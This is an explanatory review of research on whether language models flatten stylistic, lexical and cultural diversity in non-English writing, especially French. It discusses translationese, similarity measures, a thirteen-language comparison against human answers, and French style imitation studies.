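# Do language models flatten cultural and linguistic diversity in non-English writing?

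## How a model writes in French, and what it could flatten

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. People now use chat assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to draft letters, essays, articles and stories in French, Korean, Hindi and many other languages. A few companies supply most of these assistants, and the models learned mainly from English. Linguists and computer scientists therefore ask whether writing in other languages is losing variety of style, vocabulary, viewpoint and cultural reference. They call this homogenisation, or more loosely flattening, meaning that texts, writers or languages differ less from one another. The term means little without a stated comparison, because a text can only be less varied than some other text.

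### From English text to French sentences

An assistant learns French in stages, starting with pretraining. A developer repeatedly adjusts the model on a very large collection of text so that it gives a higher probability to each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model learns whatever French the collection contains, which is usually a small part of the total. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* that Meta declared only 8% of the training text of its Llama 3.1 models to be non-English. Even *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of models for French and English, has about 1,098 billion tokens of English in its training mix and 691 billion of French.

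Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue a recipe, a sermon or a forum argument in roughly the style it began. In alignment training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example answers, then having people or automated judges compare answers and adjusting the model towards the preferred ones. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, points out that raters reward more than correctness, and that this may produce a recognisable assistant style, with hedging, a positive tone and recurring words.

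A language model writes by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Before picking, the procedure raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model has written *Le vieux port était* and gives *calme* a probability of 0.60, *désert* 0.30 and *assoupi*, "drowsy", 0.10. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Many systems also apply a cut-off called top-p, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a set total. With a total of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the model would never write *assoupi* here.

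Variety can be lost at any of these points. Some kinds of French are scarce in the pretraining text. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in their review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, that next-word prediction itself also favours common phrasing and smooths over outliers. That seems only partly right, because a model with perfect predictions, sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off, would write *assoupi* as often as the people it learned from. Scarce text, alignment training and cautious decoding seem more likely causes.

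There is fairly direct evidence, though in English, that alignment training can make a model's answers more alike. The developers of the Olmo 3 models publish a copy from every training stage, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses these to compare 13 versions on fifteen tasks, from summaries to stories. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far apart they were in meaning. The average distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 for two finished assistants. Versions that learned only from rewards, without example answers or preference comparisons, kept 93% of the base model's spread. The training data also mattered, as one assistant lost 62% of the spread while learning from example answers written by just two other models.

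The role of English inside a model writing French is harder to establish. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 with *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'* and examined its intermediate layers with the logit lens, a technique that shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. English words appeared first for *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but not for *du* and *le*. Across four models, the effect mostly involved nouns and verbs, and it was weakest in the most multilingual model. Schut and colleagues conclude that models make key decisions in a space close to English.

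Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several such probes to the same internal states and got different languages. The raw logit lens leaned most towards English, while a probe that compared a state's position with those of states typical of each language leaned towards the language of the task. English also showed up less in more multilingual models. The detour through English is plausible for English-heavy models but doubtful as a general account.

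### Translationese

A model can write correct French that still reads like a translation. Gellerstam coined the word "translationese" in 1986 for the systematic properties of translated text, according to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026). Translations tend to be simpler and more explicit than original writing, and they keep habits of the source language. They usually stand out because they use some grammatically correct constructions too often, rather than because they contain mistakes.

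Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested for translationese in German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto, with English as a control. For each language they trained a classifier on human originals and human translations, mostly speeches in the European Parliament, and then ran model-written text through it. The classifier marked 60.2% of the German passages by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as translated, and 37.6% of those by Llama 3.3. In Spanish the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. Some of the models' English was also marked as translated, but this nearly disappeared on a cleaner set of speeches, while the German and Spanish results held up.

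A native German speaker who read a small sample of the Gemini sentences flagged none of them. The models mostly avoid the odd words that give a translation away, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"), but they use very common words like *auch* ("also") at unusual rates, which readers are unlikely to notice. Greek and Pashto showed less translationese than German and Spanish, which doesn't fit well with the idea that models just translate from English internally. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain fewer translations in Greek and Pashto, but they leave the cause open. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) notes that developers often build multilingual datasets by translating from English, so models do have translationese to learn from.

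The closest evidence for French comes from Guo and colleagues, who had six small, now old, open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) describe 3,722 Wikipedia subjects. They measured how far the models' vocabulary and sentence structure were from those of human articles, with zero meaning identical distributions. Two samples of human French, the reference, differed by 24 in vocabulary and 3 in structure. The models' French differed from human French by 29 to 38 in vocabulary and 11 to 24 in structure. In English, the best model's vocabulary almost matched the human reference, but the models' sentence structures were still 14 to 22 from human ones, against a reference of 4. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to the models' general style rather than the influence of English.

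The influence of English is easier to see in Chinese. A pronoun followed by an auxiliary and a verb, as in "he was named", appeared 175 times in a sample of native English, 10 times in native Chinese and 56 times in Llama 3.1's Chinese. Guo and colleagues saw a similar but weaker influence in French.

Translationese matters more outside English because English is so often the source. *Dialects of Translationese* reports that simple classifiers can identify the language a text was translated from. If French, German and Korean text all pass through English, each takes on some of the same habits, and the languages become more alike even if no single sentence looks wrong.

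### Four things that "flattening" can mean

Researchers use the word for several different findings:

- One model's answers resemble each other. Someone who asks an assistant fifty times for the opening of a story set in Marseille may get much the same harbour fifty times.
- Different models resemble each other, so that a writer who switches from one company's assistant to another's gains little.
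- People who use models write more alike than they did before, or than people who do without.
- Different languages come to carry the same words, examples and assumptions, as when a French answer about renting a flat presumes American rules.

How much a model's answers vary can be independent of how French they are. A model could give fifty nearly identical answers that are thoroughly French, or fifty different ones that are all effectively set in the United States.

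Inferring changes in human writing from model text needs the most care, because people may rewrite a draft, keep one sentence of it, or use an assistant only to fix grammatical agreement. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) treat the fear of cultural loss as a claim about displacement. To support it, someone must measure both model text and the human expression it replaces, and show that the model text is narrower. Juzek similarly notes that detecting machine-written text does not show that human language has changed. Sameness in the output is still a reason to worry. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* that most people hear from many different humans but consult the same model, so one model that varies less than a crowd could narrow the thinking of everyone who relies on it.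 That argument concerns exposure, and showing an effect on people's writing would require evidence from writers.

Uniformity is sometimes what a user wants, as with the spelling of *développement* or the name of France's capital. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that factual questions and safety call for consistent answers, while creative work and the representation of cultures call for varied ones. Variety can also fall because a model gives fewer wrong answers, which is an improvement. On a set of short programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues attributed only 38% of the narrowing to correct answers growing more alike, and the rest to wrong answers dropping out. On a test of following instructions, however, 83% of the narrowing remained among the correct answers. Researchers who report a loss of variety therefore need to specify what kind was lost and whether the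 loss matters.

### Counting words and comparing meanings

Lexical diversity is the number of different words in a text of a given length. *Le chat voit le chien* has five words, four of them different, which gives a ratio of 0.8. Words repeat more as a text goes on, so a long essay scores below a short one by the same person. A common fix is to compute the ratio for every stretch of 50 consecutive words and average the results. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, used this average and five other measures to compare 120 English essays by four versions of ChatGPT with 240 by people whose education ranged from a high-school diploma to a doctorate. The ChatGPT essays scored higher on all six.

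So writing can be flattened even when its vocabulary is varied. Lexical diversity within a text doesn't measure meaning, or whether a thousand essays all draw on the same rich stock of words. When Karouzos and colleagues asked models for stories, one assistant varied its wording more than the base model did, but its stories were closer in meaning. The index of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

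Another approach is to compare word frequencies in published text before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, studied 398,296 abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. Lee projected each word's earlier trend forward and treated any excess as a sign of LLM influence. The verb *sisahada*, "suggest", appeared in 21.4% of abstracts from 2026, compared with the 5.3% the trend predicted. The plainer *araboda*, "look into", fell to a quarter of its expected rate.

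A surplus like this can come from noise or from changes in the subjects journals cover. Lee ran the same calculation on years before ChatGPT, when there should be no surplus, and got between 0.1 and 2.2 percentage points, so a surplus of that size counts as noise. Lee's broader estimate was that models had processed at least 33.0% of the 2026 abstracts. When Lee kept only words that three language-model annotators all classed as style, to exclude changes in subject, 14.7 percentage points of that remained. Inflection can also hide a real change. Korean verbs take many endings, as French ones do, so Lee grouped the forms of each verb. Counting *souligne*, *soulignent* and *soulignait* separately would split a rise in *souligner* into many small ones.

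A surplus of a word can come from text that a model drafted or from people who have picked up the model's vocabulary. These are different kinds of language change, and refining the count can't separate them. A word's rise reduces variety only when it crowds out alternatives, as the fall of *araboda* suggests, or when the same favoured words rise in many languages at once. To look for such a shared rise, Juzek identified the words in each language that a model uses more than people do, then compared how often they appeared in news text from 2020–2021 and from 2023–2024.

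Comparisons of meaning rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual score for closeness is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. For *n* answers with embeddings *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, Davey and colleagues define mean pairwise similarity as

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{z_i^\top z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}$$

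which is simply the average over all pairs. Take three answers by a model to one French question. If the three pairs score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the mean is 0.85. If three people's answers to the same question average 0.65, the model's set is the less varied one, by 0.20. (These numbers are invented too.)

The 0.85 alone would show very little. A 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind" and treated similarities above 0.7 or 0.8 as signs of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed its data. Answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11, but answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs pass 0.8. Much of the score therefore reflects a shared topic. It doesn't explain all of the similarity, since the original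 same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

An average score also can't distinguish a set of answers that mostly share one image from a set that are all moderately alike. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 time metaphors, 80.5% used the river, and the rest were spread over sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and dozens of other images. Gibberish scores as diverse because it resembles nothing else, a problem Davey and colleagues found with the smallest models outside English. Embeddings mainly track meaning, so they would probably place a Quebec phrasing and a Parisian one close together, and the score would not show the loss of either.

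Embedding models are often trained on English-heavy data, which might make French or Basque answers look more alike than they are. Davey and colleagues guard against this with a check that uses no embeddings. They take every four-character sequence in two answers and divide the number the answers share by the number that occur in either. *Le lac* and *le lit* share one of their five distinct sequences, so they score 0.2. The check captures meaning only crudely, but it doesn't depend on English training data.

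The remaining difficulty is collecting human answers for comparison. People cannot answer the same question fifty times afresh, so researchers compare a model's repeated answers with single answers from several people, and they need to know that people wrote those answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small pilot set from paid crowd workers but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

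## Answers to the same question in thirteen languages

Volunteers for the crowdsourcing project OpenAssistant created a collection in which several people answer the same question, in French as well as in English. In October 2026, researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, used it to extend a well-known study that had covered only English and had no human answers.

### The English study

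Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how varied assistants' answers are when a request has no single right answer. They collected 26,070 open-ended English requests from real messages to GPT-4, and chose 100 for the main test after people had checked that each was open-ended. They ran more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, settings that allow fairly varied answers.

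For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the mean pairwise similarity of the 50 answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise an imaginary line of iPhone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models answered a request for a motto with the same nine words, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

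To measure how much the models overlap, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, took the 50 most similar, and counted the models that had written them. The average was about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, and that the 50 most similar would all come from one model if the models were completely distinct. So the models overlap a good deal but remain distinguishable.

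The bigger weakness is that the study compares models only with models. Its only reference point was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. People also repeat each other when a question pushes them towards one answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of completing "as busy as a". The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that keeps comparing time to a river might be less varied than people or might be copying them faithfully.

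Some English-language work does compare models with people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of how models judge legal questions, cites Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' answers to standard creativity tests resemble one another much more than people's do, even after accounting for differences in response structure.

### Fifty answers from each model, three from people

The OpenAssistant volunteers wrote both sides of conversations with an imaginary assistant, and several of them often replied to the same opening message. Davey and colleagues used the project's second release, which has 135,174 messages in 28 languages. They kept the thirteen languages in which most prompts had at least three human replies: English, French, Spanish, German, Italian, Catalan, Brazilian Portuguese, Polish, Russian, Basque, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. They sampled 30 prompts per language,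 so the French comparison includes about 90 short texts written by humans.

The researchers ran 23 models whose weights anyone can download, from five families: Qwen3, Gemma 3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Aya Expanse. The models range from 270 million to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, which gave 448,500 answers. They used the same decoding settings and OpenAI embedding model as in the English study, and did not vary the settings because Jiang and colleagues had found that a decoding method meant to produce more varied answers made little difference.

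Two answers by the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers by two different models and 0.657 for answers by two people. Same-model similarity was higher than human similarity for each of the 23 models and in each of the 13 languages. The gap was significant in 271 of the 299 combinations of model and language after correction for the number of tests.

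Asking a second model instead of asking the first one again therefore recovers about half of the missing variety. This held on all 390 prompts. But in 12 of the 13 languages, including French, two models' answers were still significantly more alike than two people's. In Basque, people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

Models are close to each other even when they come from different families. Eight of the 23 models belong to the Qwen3 family, so pairs of related models do affect the average. But Davey and colleagues also compared the families with each other, and the least similar pair of families still scored 0.717, against 0.657 for people.

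### Changing the measure

Because the OpenAI embedding model might favour English, Davey and colleagues ran all the answers through two other embedding models. BGE-M3 was built for searching text in many languages and is unrelated to any of the tested models, while Qwen3-Embedding is related to one of the tested families. They also compared answers by their overlap in four-character sequences and repeated some of the measurements on shortened answers.

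The table shows the gap on each measure, averaged over the 23 models. The gap is the similarity between two answers from the same model minus the similarity between two people's answers.

| Measure | French | English | Basque | All 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.231 | 0.251 | 0.076 | 0.200 |
| BGE-M3 embeddings | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.049 | 0.143 |
| BGE-M3, first 500 characters | 0.155 | 0.144 | 0.046 | 0.134 |
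| Qwen3 embeddings | 0.212 | 0.203 | 0.107 | 0.200 |
| Four-character overlap | 0.149 | 0.174 | 0.001 | 0.141 |
| Four-character overlap, first 500 characters | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.004 | 0.138 |

The gap is positive in every language on every measure, although in Basque it nearly disappears when measured without embeddings. BGE-M3 gives smaller gaps mainly because it places the human answers closer together, at 0.727. It ranks the combinations of model and language in almost the same order as the OpenAI embeddings do.

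French is above the thirteen-language average on all six measures, but its rank depends on the measure. It has the third-largest gap under the OpenAI embeddings and the sixth-largest on four-character overlap. The three embedding models broadly agree on the order of the languages, but four-character overlap gives a quite different order, and only Basque keeps the same place, last, on every measure. French ranking ahead of Italian, for example, therefore doesn't mean much.

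The four-character check deserves more weight than a third embedding model would, because embedding models may share the same faults. The check compares only spelling. *Il pleut* ("it is raining") has five four-character sequences and *il pleure* ("he is crying") has six. They share four of the seven distinct sequences, so they score 0.57. *Il pleut* and *l'averse tombe* ("the shower is falling") mean nearly the same thing but score zero. The check therefore detects repeated wording but misses ideas repeated in new words. Across all the languages, two answers from the same model scored 0.275 on average and two people's answers scored 0.133, so one model's answers overlap in wording about twice as much as different people's do.

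Length could distort this, since long texts on one subject have more chances to share a sequence. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer at 500 characters and measured again, the French gap in four-character overlap went from 0.149 to 0.148. This suggests that length doesn't explain the gap, but it isn't conclusive. The cut shortened 80% of the models' answers and only 38% of the human ones, so it mostly compared the openings of model answers with complete human answers, and openings are probably the most formulaic part. The researchers acknowledge that the method is crude. A better test would instruct the models to write at human length, which they rarely do unprompted. For 63% of the combinations of model and prompt, none of the 50 answers was that short.

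Five of the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers left this reasoning in the text they compared. The first 500 characters from these models are probably almost all reasoning, so these models' figures are a poor guide to how varied their finished French is. The other 18 models don't have this problem and also show the gap, so it can't account for the overall result.

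### When broken text looks varied

Davey and colleagues read the output of the smallest models, Gemma 3 with 270 million and one billion parameters, and found incoherent strings of characters in Japanese and Basque. This output scored as highly varied, so the high scores don't make these models an exception to the pattern above.

Mean pairwise similarity can't tell a new idea from no idea. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model gives ten answers to a question about baking bread. Eight are sensible and much alike, with a similarity of 0.85 for each pair. The other two are gibberish, and score 0.30 against everything, including each other. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 28 are between sensible answers and 17 involve gibberish, so the mean is

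$$\frac{28 \times 0.85 + 17 \times 0.30}{45} \approx 0.64$$

which is slightly more varied than the human answers in the study. A reader would have got the same recipe eight times and nothing usable twice.

The same fault affects the comparison between models. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than two people. All eight exceptions involved either the smallest Gemma or the smallest Qwen3, whose text outside English was also incoherent. A low similarity score therefore isn't evidence that a small model for a minority language keeps more variety than a large one until someone has read the text.

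### Better French, less varied answers

With the OpenAI embeddings, the gap runs from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian. Davey and colleagues tested four possible reasons for such differences:

- How well the model handles the language. They had each model translate 1,012 English sentences and scored the result by its overlap with a reference translation.
- How much text exists in the language, for which they used the number of Wikipedia articles.
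- How richly the language inflects its words, which they estimated from the number of different word forms in a fixed set of translated sentences.
- How many tokens the model needs for the same content, compared with English. French takes between 1.35 and 1.63 times as many, depending on the model family, and Basque between 1.58 and 1.88.

They put all four into one regression. In symbols, for model *m* and language *ℓ*,

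$$\text{gap}_{m\ell} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_{m\ell} + \beta_2 W_\ell + \beta_3 F_\ell + \beta_4 T_{m\ell} + u_m + v_\ell + \varepsilon_{m\ell}$$

where *C* is the translation score, *W* the amount of text, *F* the variety of word forms and *T* the token cost, each in standard deviations. The terms *u* and *v* let every model and every language have its own typical gap, and *ε* is the remaining error. Without *v* the regression would treat a dozen languages as hundreds of independent observations and find patterns too easily.

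Only the translation score reliably predicted the size of the gap. A score one standard deviation higher for translating into a language went with a gap 0.036 to 0.039 wider, depending on the embedding model, compared with an average gap of 0.14 to 0.20. The other three coefficients were indistinguishable from zero in all three embedding spaces. Broken text doesn't explain the link, which became slightly stronger when the researchers dropped the 22 combinations in which fewer than 80% of the answers were in the right language.

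The link between translation score and gap holds across models more than across languages. Among models writing French, those that know French better tend to give more uniform answers. But the link disappears when results are averaged by language (rank correlation 0.06), so models' better knowledge of Russian doesn't necessarily explain why Russian has a wider gap than Portuguese.

The conclusion that the amount of text doesn't matter is shakier. The analysis covered at most twelve languages (it left out English, the source language of the translations), and only Basque had little text online, so the regression could easily have missed a moderate effect. More text also presumably makes a model better at a language, so controlling for the translation score may remove the effect that text has by improving the model. Without any controls, the similarity of the models' answers rose with the number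 of Wikipedia articles (a rank correlation of 0.52), while the similarity of the human answers did not (0.02).

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) finds a similar pattern when comparing models' simulated survey answers on abortion and immigration with those of real respondents in American election studies. Llama 8B, a small model, was often less accurate but tended to give more varied answers, which the paper interprets as support for a trade-off between accuracy and variety.

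Davey and colleagues suspect that alignment training explains why more competent models give more uniform answers. The OLMo 2 and Mistral models gave the most varied answers, and the researchers speculate that developers steered these families less heavily. Aya Expanse, which its developers tuned for multilingual use, varied less in most languages, and the Qwen models varied little in Chinese. If the more competent models have had more alignment training, competence would be a proxy for it. But alignment may not be the whole cause, since Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, produced similar convergence in base models by prompting alone.

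A less worrying explanation is that good models give less varied answers because they make fewer mistakes. Davey and colleagues call their prompts open-ended, but they sampled from all prompts with enough human replies and describe no step that removes factual questions. OpenAssistant's rules encouraged questions that people might put to a search engine. A model with good French will answer such a question correctly all fifty times, while a weak model can make many different mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues saw wrong answers drop out this way on programming problems, but nobody separated right answers from wrong ones here.

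The translation test may also directly favour models that give uniform answers. It scores translations by their overlap with one reference, so a model that always picks the conventional French phrase will tend to score well, and conventional phrasing also makes a model's fifty answers alike. How much this contributes is unclear.

Davey and colleagues call their result an association. They didn't vary the models' competence, training data or alignment, so they don't claim that better French makes a model's answers less varied. But they conclude that the effect may grow as models improve in more languages. That forecast depends on a causal link, or at least a common cause that persists, and the study can't establish either.

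### Who counts as the human baseline

The main comparison sets one model against several people. The researchers say they chose it because they worry about many people relying on one assistant. It can look unfair, since a single person who answered the same question fifty times might be at least as repetitive as any model. The researchers also compare different models with different people, which has the same form on both sides. That gap is 0.093, less than half of the 0.200 for a single model. The larger gap is the better guide to how much variety one user of one assistant loses, and the smaller one to whether models as a group are less varied than people.

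The difference in sample size makes the estimate from three answers noisier, but it doesn't bias it towards variety. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs and three answers make only three, but in both cases the mean over pairs estimates the expected similarity of two answers drawn at random. The researchers compared character sequences pair by pair for this reason, since counting the distinct sequences in each set of answers would make a larger set look more repetitive.

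Who the volunteers were and what they were doing matters more. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's first release. Under the guidelines, volunteers were to answer as an assistant would rather than as themselves, in a polite, friendly and concise way. They were also to keep a consistent style and tone, and to present at least two common viewpoints if someone asked for the assistant's opinion. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of very active users wrote a large share of the messages.

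Kilcher and colleagues accept that some of the "human" text was probably machine-written, although the rules forbade pasting from ChatGPT. The organisers banned people who did it and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model".

Nearly all of this would make the human answers more alike, so a broader group of French speakers writing in their own voices would probably show a wider gap. If a handful of enthusiasts wrote most of the Basque replies, that could help explain why those replies resemble each other more than two models' answers do, although this is a guess. Differences in volunteers' effort, however, make the human answers less alike, because a two-line reply and a careful page count as different even if both give the same advice.

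Part of the gap may come from style rather than ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models' English answers with different ideas still score about 0.7 for similarity to each other. Two people's answers in the KTH study averaged only 0.657. The prompts are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models may write long, orderly answers in the same register even when their ideas differ. Nobody labelled the ideas in the thirteen-language data, so we can't divide the French gap of 0.231 into shared ideas and shared style. A French teacher reading thirty essays might mind shared style as much as shared ideas, but the remedies would be different.

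Comparisons between languages have another weakness. Volunteers wrote the prompts separately in each language, so the French prompts may cover subjects that invite more or less agreement than the German ones. Comparisons between models and people within French don't have this problem, because both answered the same 30 prompts.

The choice of languages is narrow too. Ten of the 13 are European, and none is Arabic, Turkish, Korean, Indonesian or a South Asian language. Davey and colleagues had planned to cover the 10 to 20 languages with the most native speakers, but they say they know of no other multilingual collection of open-ended prompts with three or more human answers each. The narrow choice mainly limits the claims about what predicts the gap and hardly affects the results for French.

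The absence of proprietary models matters more, because most people who write with an assistant in French use ChatGPT or one of its commercial rivals. The nearest evidence is in English. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 50 metaphors on each of twelve topics from fifteen models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the same embedding model, the mean similarity between answers from one model was 0.805. Some of the fifteen are older models, such as GPT-4o, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the average would have dropped if the newer generation had fixed the repetition. The same models probably aren't much more varied in French, but the KTH researchers tested only models with open weights.

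## Styles of French: presidential speeches, literary imitation and regional French

A model that gives similar answers by default may still write differently when asked. Researchers have tested this in French by having models imitate presidents and novelists. For regional French, they have mostly tested whether models recognise or understand regional words, and these tests give little evidence of which words models choose when they write.

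### ChatGPT's New Year addresses

The French president addresses the nation every 31 December. In *ChatGPT as speechwriter for the French presidents*, Labbé, Labbé and Savoy (2024) compared the twenty addresses from 2002 to 2021, five each by Jacques Chirac, Nicolas Sarkozy, François Hollande and Emmanuel Macron, with versions written by ChatGPT. They showed ChatGPT each real speech and asked it to write an address for the same president and year. They then labelled every word with its part of speech and dictionary form, so that *doit* and *devons* both count as *devoir* ("must"). The presidents' speeches total 30,935 words and ChatGPT's total 16,699.

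Labbé and colleagues don't say which version of ChatGPT they used. They list Bard, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 among its rivals and mention a lawsuit from December 2023, so the test probably dates from around the start of 2024. Newer models may well do better.

The table gives some of the differences, as rates per thousand words.

| Category or word | Presidents | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Common nouns | 193.5 | 207.1 |
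| Possessives (*notre*, *mon*) | 33.0 | 42.8 |
| Numbers | 19.1 | 25.9 |
| Pronouns | 114.7 | 89.0 |
| Adverbs | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| *nous* ("we", "us") | 16.10 | 24.28 |
| *devoir* ("must") | 3.62 | 7.27 |
| *falloir* ("to be necessary") | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| *aussi* ("also") | 3.49 | 0.87 |
| *également* ("also") | 0.29 | 3.71 |
| *défi* ("challenge") | 0.52 | 4.14 |

In some cases ChatGPT replaces one word with another. It uses *aussi* and *également*, which both mean "also", about as often as the presidents do (4.58 times per thousand words against 3.78), but shifts toward the more formal *également*. *Il faut*, the everyday way to say that something must happen, almost disappears, and a rate of 0.07 implies about one use of *falloir* in all twenty speeches. The pronoun *on*, an informal "we" or "one", falls by 92%, the negative *ne* by 48% and the imperfect tense by 71%.

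Labbé and colleagues attribute much of this to ambiguous word forms. For example, the presidents say *ce soir* ("this evening"), but *ce* can also be a pronoun before a verb, which they think makes *soir* a less likely next word. I find that explanation weak because the model takes the whole preceding text into account. The presidents wrote their speeches to be heard, and ChatGPT seems to have shifted them towards formal written prose, which uses more nouns and fewer pronouns, adverbs and negatives.

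Part of the overuse may only reflect length. ChatGPT's speeches were about half as long as the real ones, and speakers mention the new year and offer good wishes about as often in a short speech as in a long one. That alone would raise the rate of numbers and of words like *année* ("year"). Length can't explain the overuse of *défi* ("challenge"), which ChatGPT used eight times as often, usually in stock phrases such as *relever les défis* ("rise to the challenges").

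Sentence length is the clearest sign of lost variety. The presidents' sentences averaged 21.0 words and ChatGPT's 21.7, but the presidents' varied more in length, with a standard deviation of 16.4 words against 10.9 for ChatGPT. The presidents mixed very short sentences with very long ones, while most of ChatGPT's sentences had between 15 and 39 words.

All this happened with the real speech in the prompt. Since Labbé and colleagues made no run without one, their study can't show how much a sample speech helps. They do conclude that it let ChatGPT imitate the speeches well, and they base this on a measure of vocabulary called intertextual distance. For two texts *A* and *B* of similar length, it adds up the differences in how often each word *w* occurs and divides by the total length:

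$$D(A,B)=\frac{\sum_w |F_A(w)-F_B(w)|}{N_A+N_B}$$

Two 1,000-word speeches that share 800 words and have 200 each of their own would score 400/2,000, or 0.2. Labbé and colleagues consider it plausible that two French texts from the same period have a single author if they score below 0.25. They found that this measure, which had detected older text generators, no longer detected ChatGPT's speeches. So an imitation can pass a test of overall vocabulary even if its sentences are much more regular than the original's.

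The word and sentence counts pool the four presidents' speeches. They show that ChatGPT's speeches differ from real ones, but not whether its imitations of Chirac and Macron are more alike than the two presidents' real speeches.

### Proust, Céline and Yourcenar on a Paris bus

*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), a more recent experiment by researchers at Sorbonne University, keeps the subject fixed and varies the author. It starts from Stéphane Tufféry's book *Le style mode d'emploi*, which recounts one Paris bus journey in many different styles. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash to rewrite 96 of these versions in the style of three authors: Marcel Proust, known for very long sentences; Louis-Ferdinand Céline, who wrote in a spoken, slangy French; and Marguerite Yourcenar, whose prose is balanced and full of historical reference.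 They compared the resulting 864 imitations with the 96 Tufféry texts and 96 real passages by each of the three authors, for a total of 1,248 texts.

To measure how well the imitations captured each style, the researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the real passages by the three authors, using sequences of three to five characters. It named the right author for 96.6% of the remaining real passages and the intended author for 66.4% of the imitations, compared with 33% for random guessing. Imitations of Céline were the easiest to recognise (72.2%) and those of Proust the hardest (60.1%). Mistral Large's imitations were recognised most often (76.0%) and GPT-4o's least often (55.9%).

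The classifier may have learned subjects as well as styles, so its lower score on the imitations does not necessarily mean that a third of the style was lost. The real passages come from one book per author, so the classifier could identify Yourcenar by words about the emperor Hadrian, which a story about a bus would lack. Its score would probably fall somewhat even with perfect imitations. The study has no human imitations for comparison, and a good human parody of Proust might not score 96.6% either.

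A second classifier partly avoids this problem by using only function words, the small grammatical words such as *de*, *que* and *mais* that depend less on the subject. It identified 82.8% of the real passages and 53.4% of the imitations. The rate was 76.0% for imitations of Yourcenar, but 40.3% for Proust and 43.8% for Céline, and Gemini's imitations of Céline scored 28.1%, below chance. The models seem to imitate an author's conspicuous features better than the underlying grammatical habits. Their French may have a neutral, balanced grammar that happens to resemble Yourcenar's, although the scores alone can't confirm that.

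The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether embeddings reflect a text's style as well as its meaning. They measured how widely each group of texts spread out in the embeddings of thirteen models, and compared this with features such as sentence length, parts of speech and names. The spread was related to names, letters, sentence structure and parts of speech in the real passages by Proust, and mostly to names and variety of vocabulary in the imitations. But all of these correlations are weak. The strongest, 0.21 for names in Yourcenar, accounts for less than 5% of the variation, which fits with embeddings mainly reflecting meaning.

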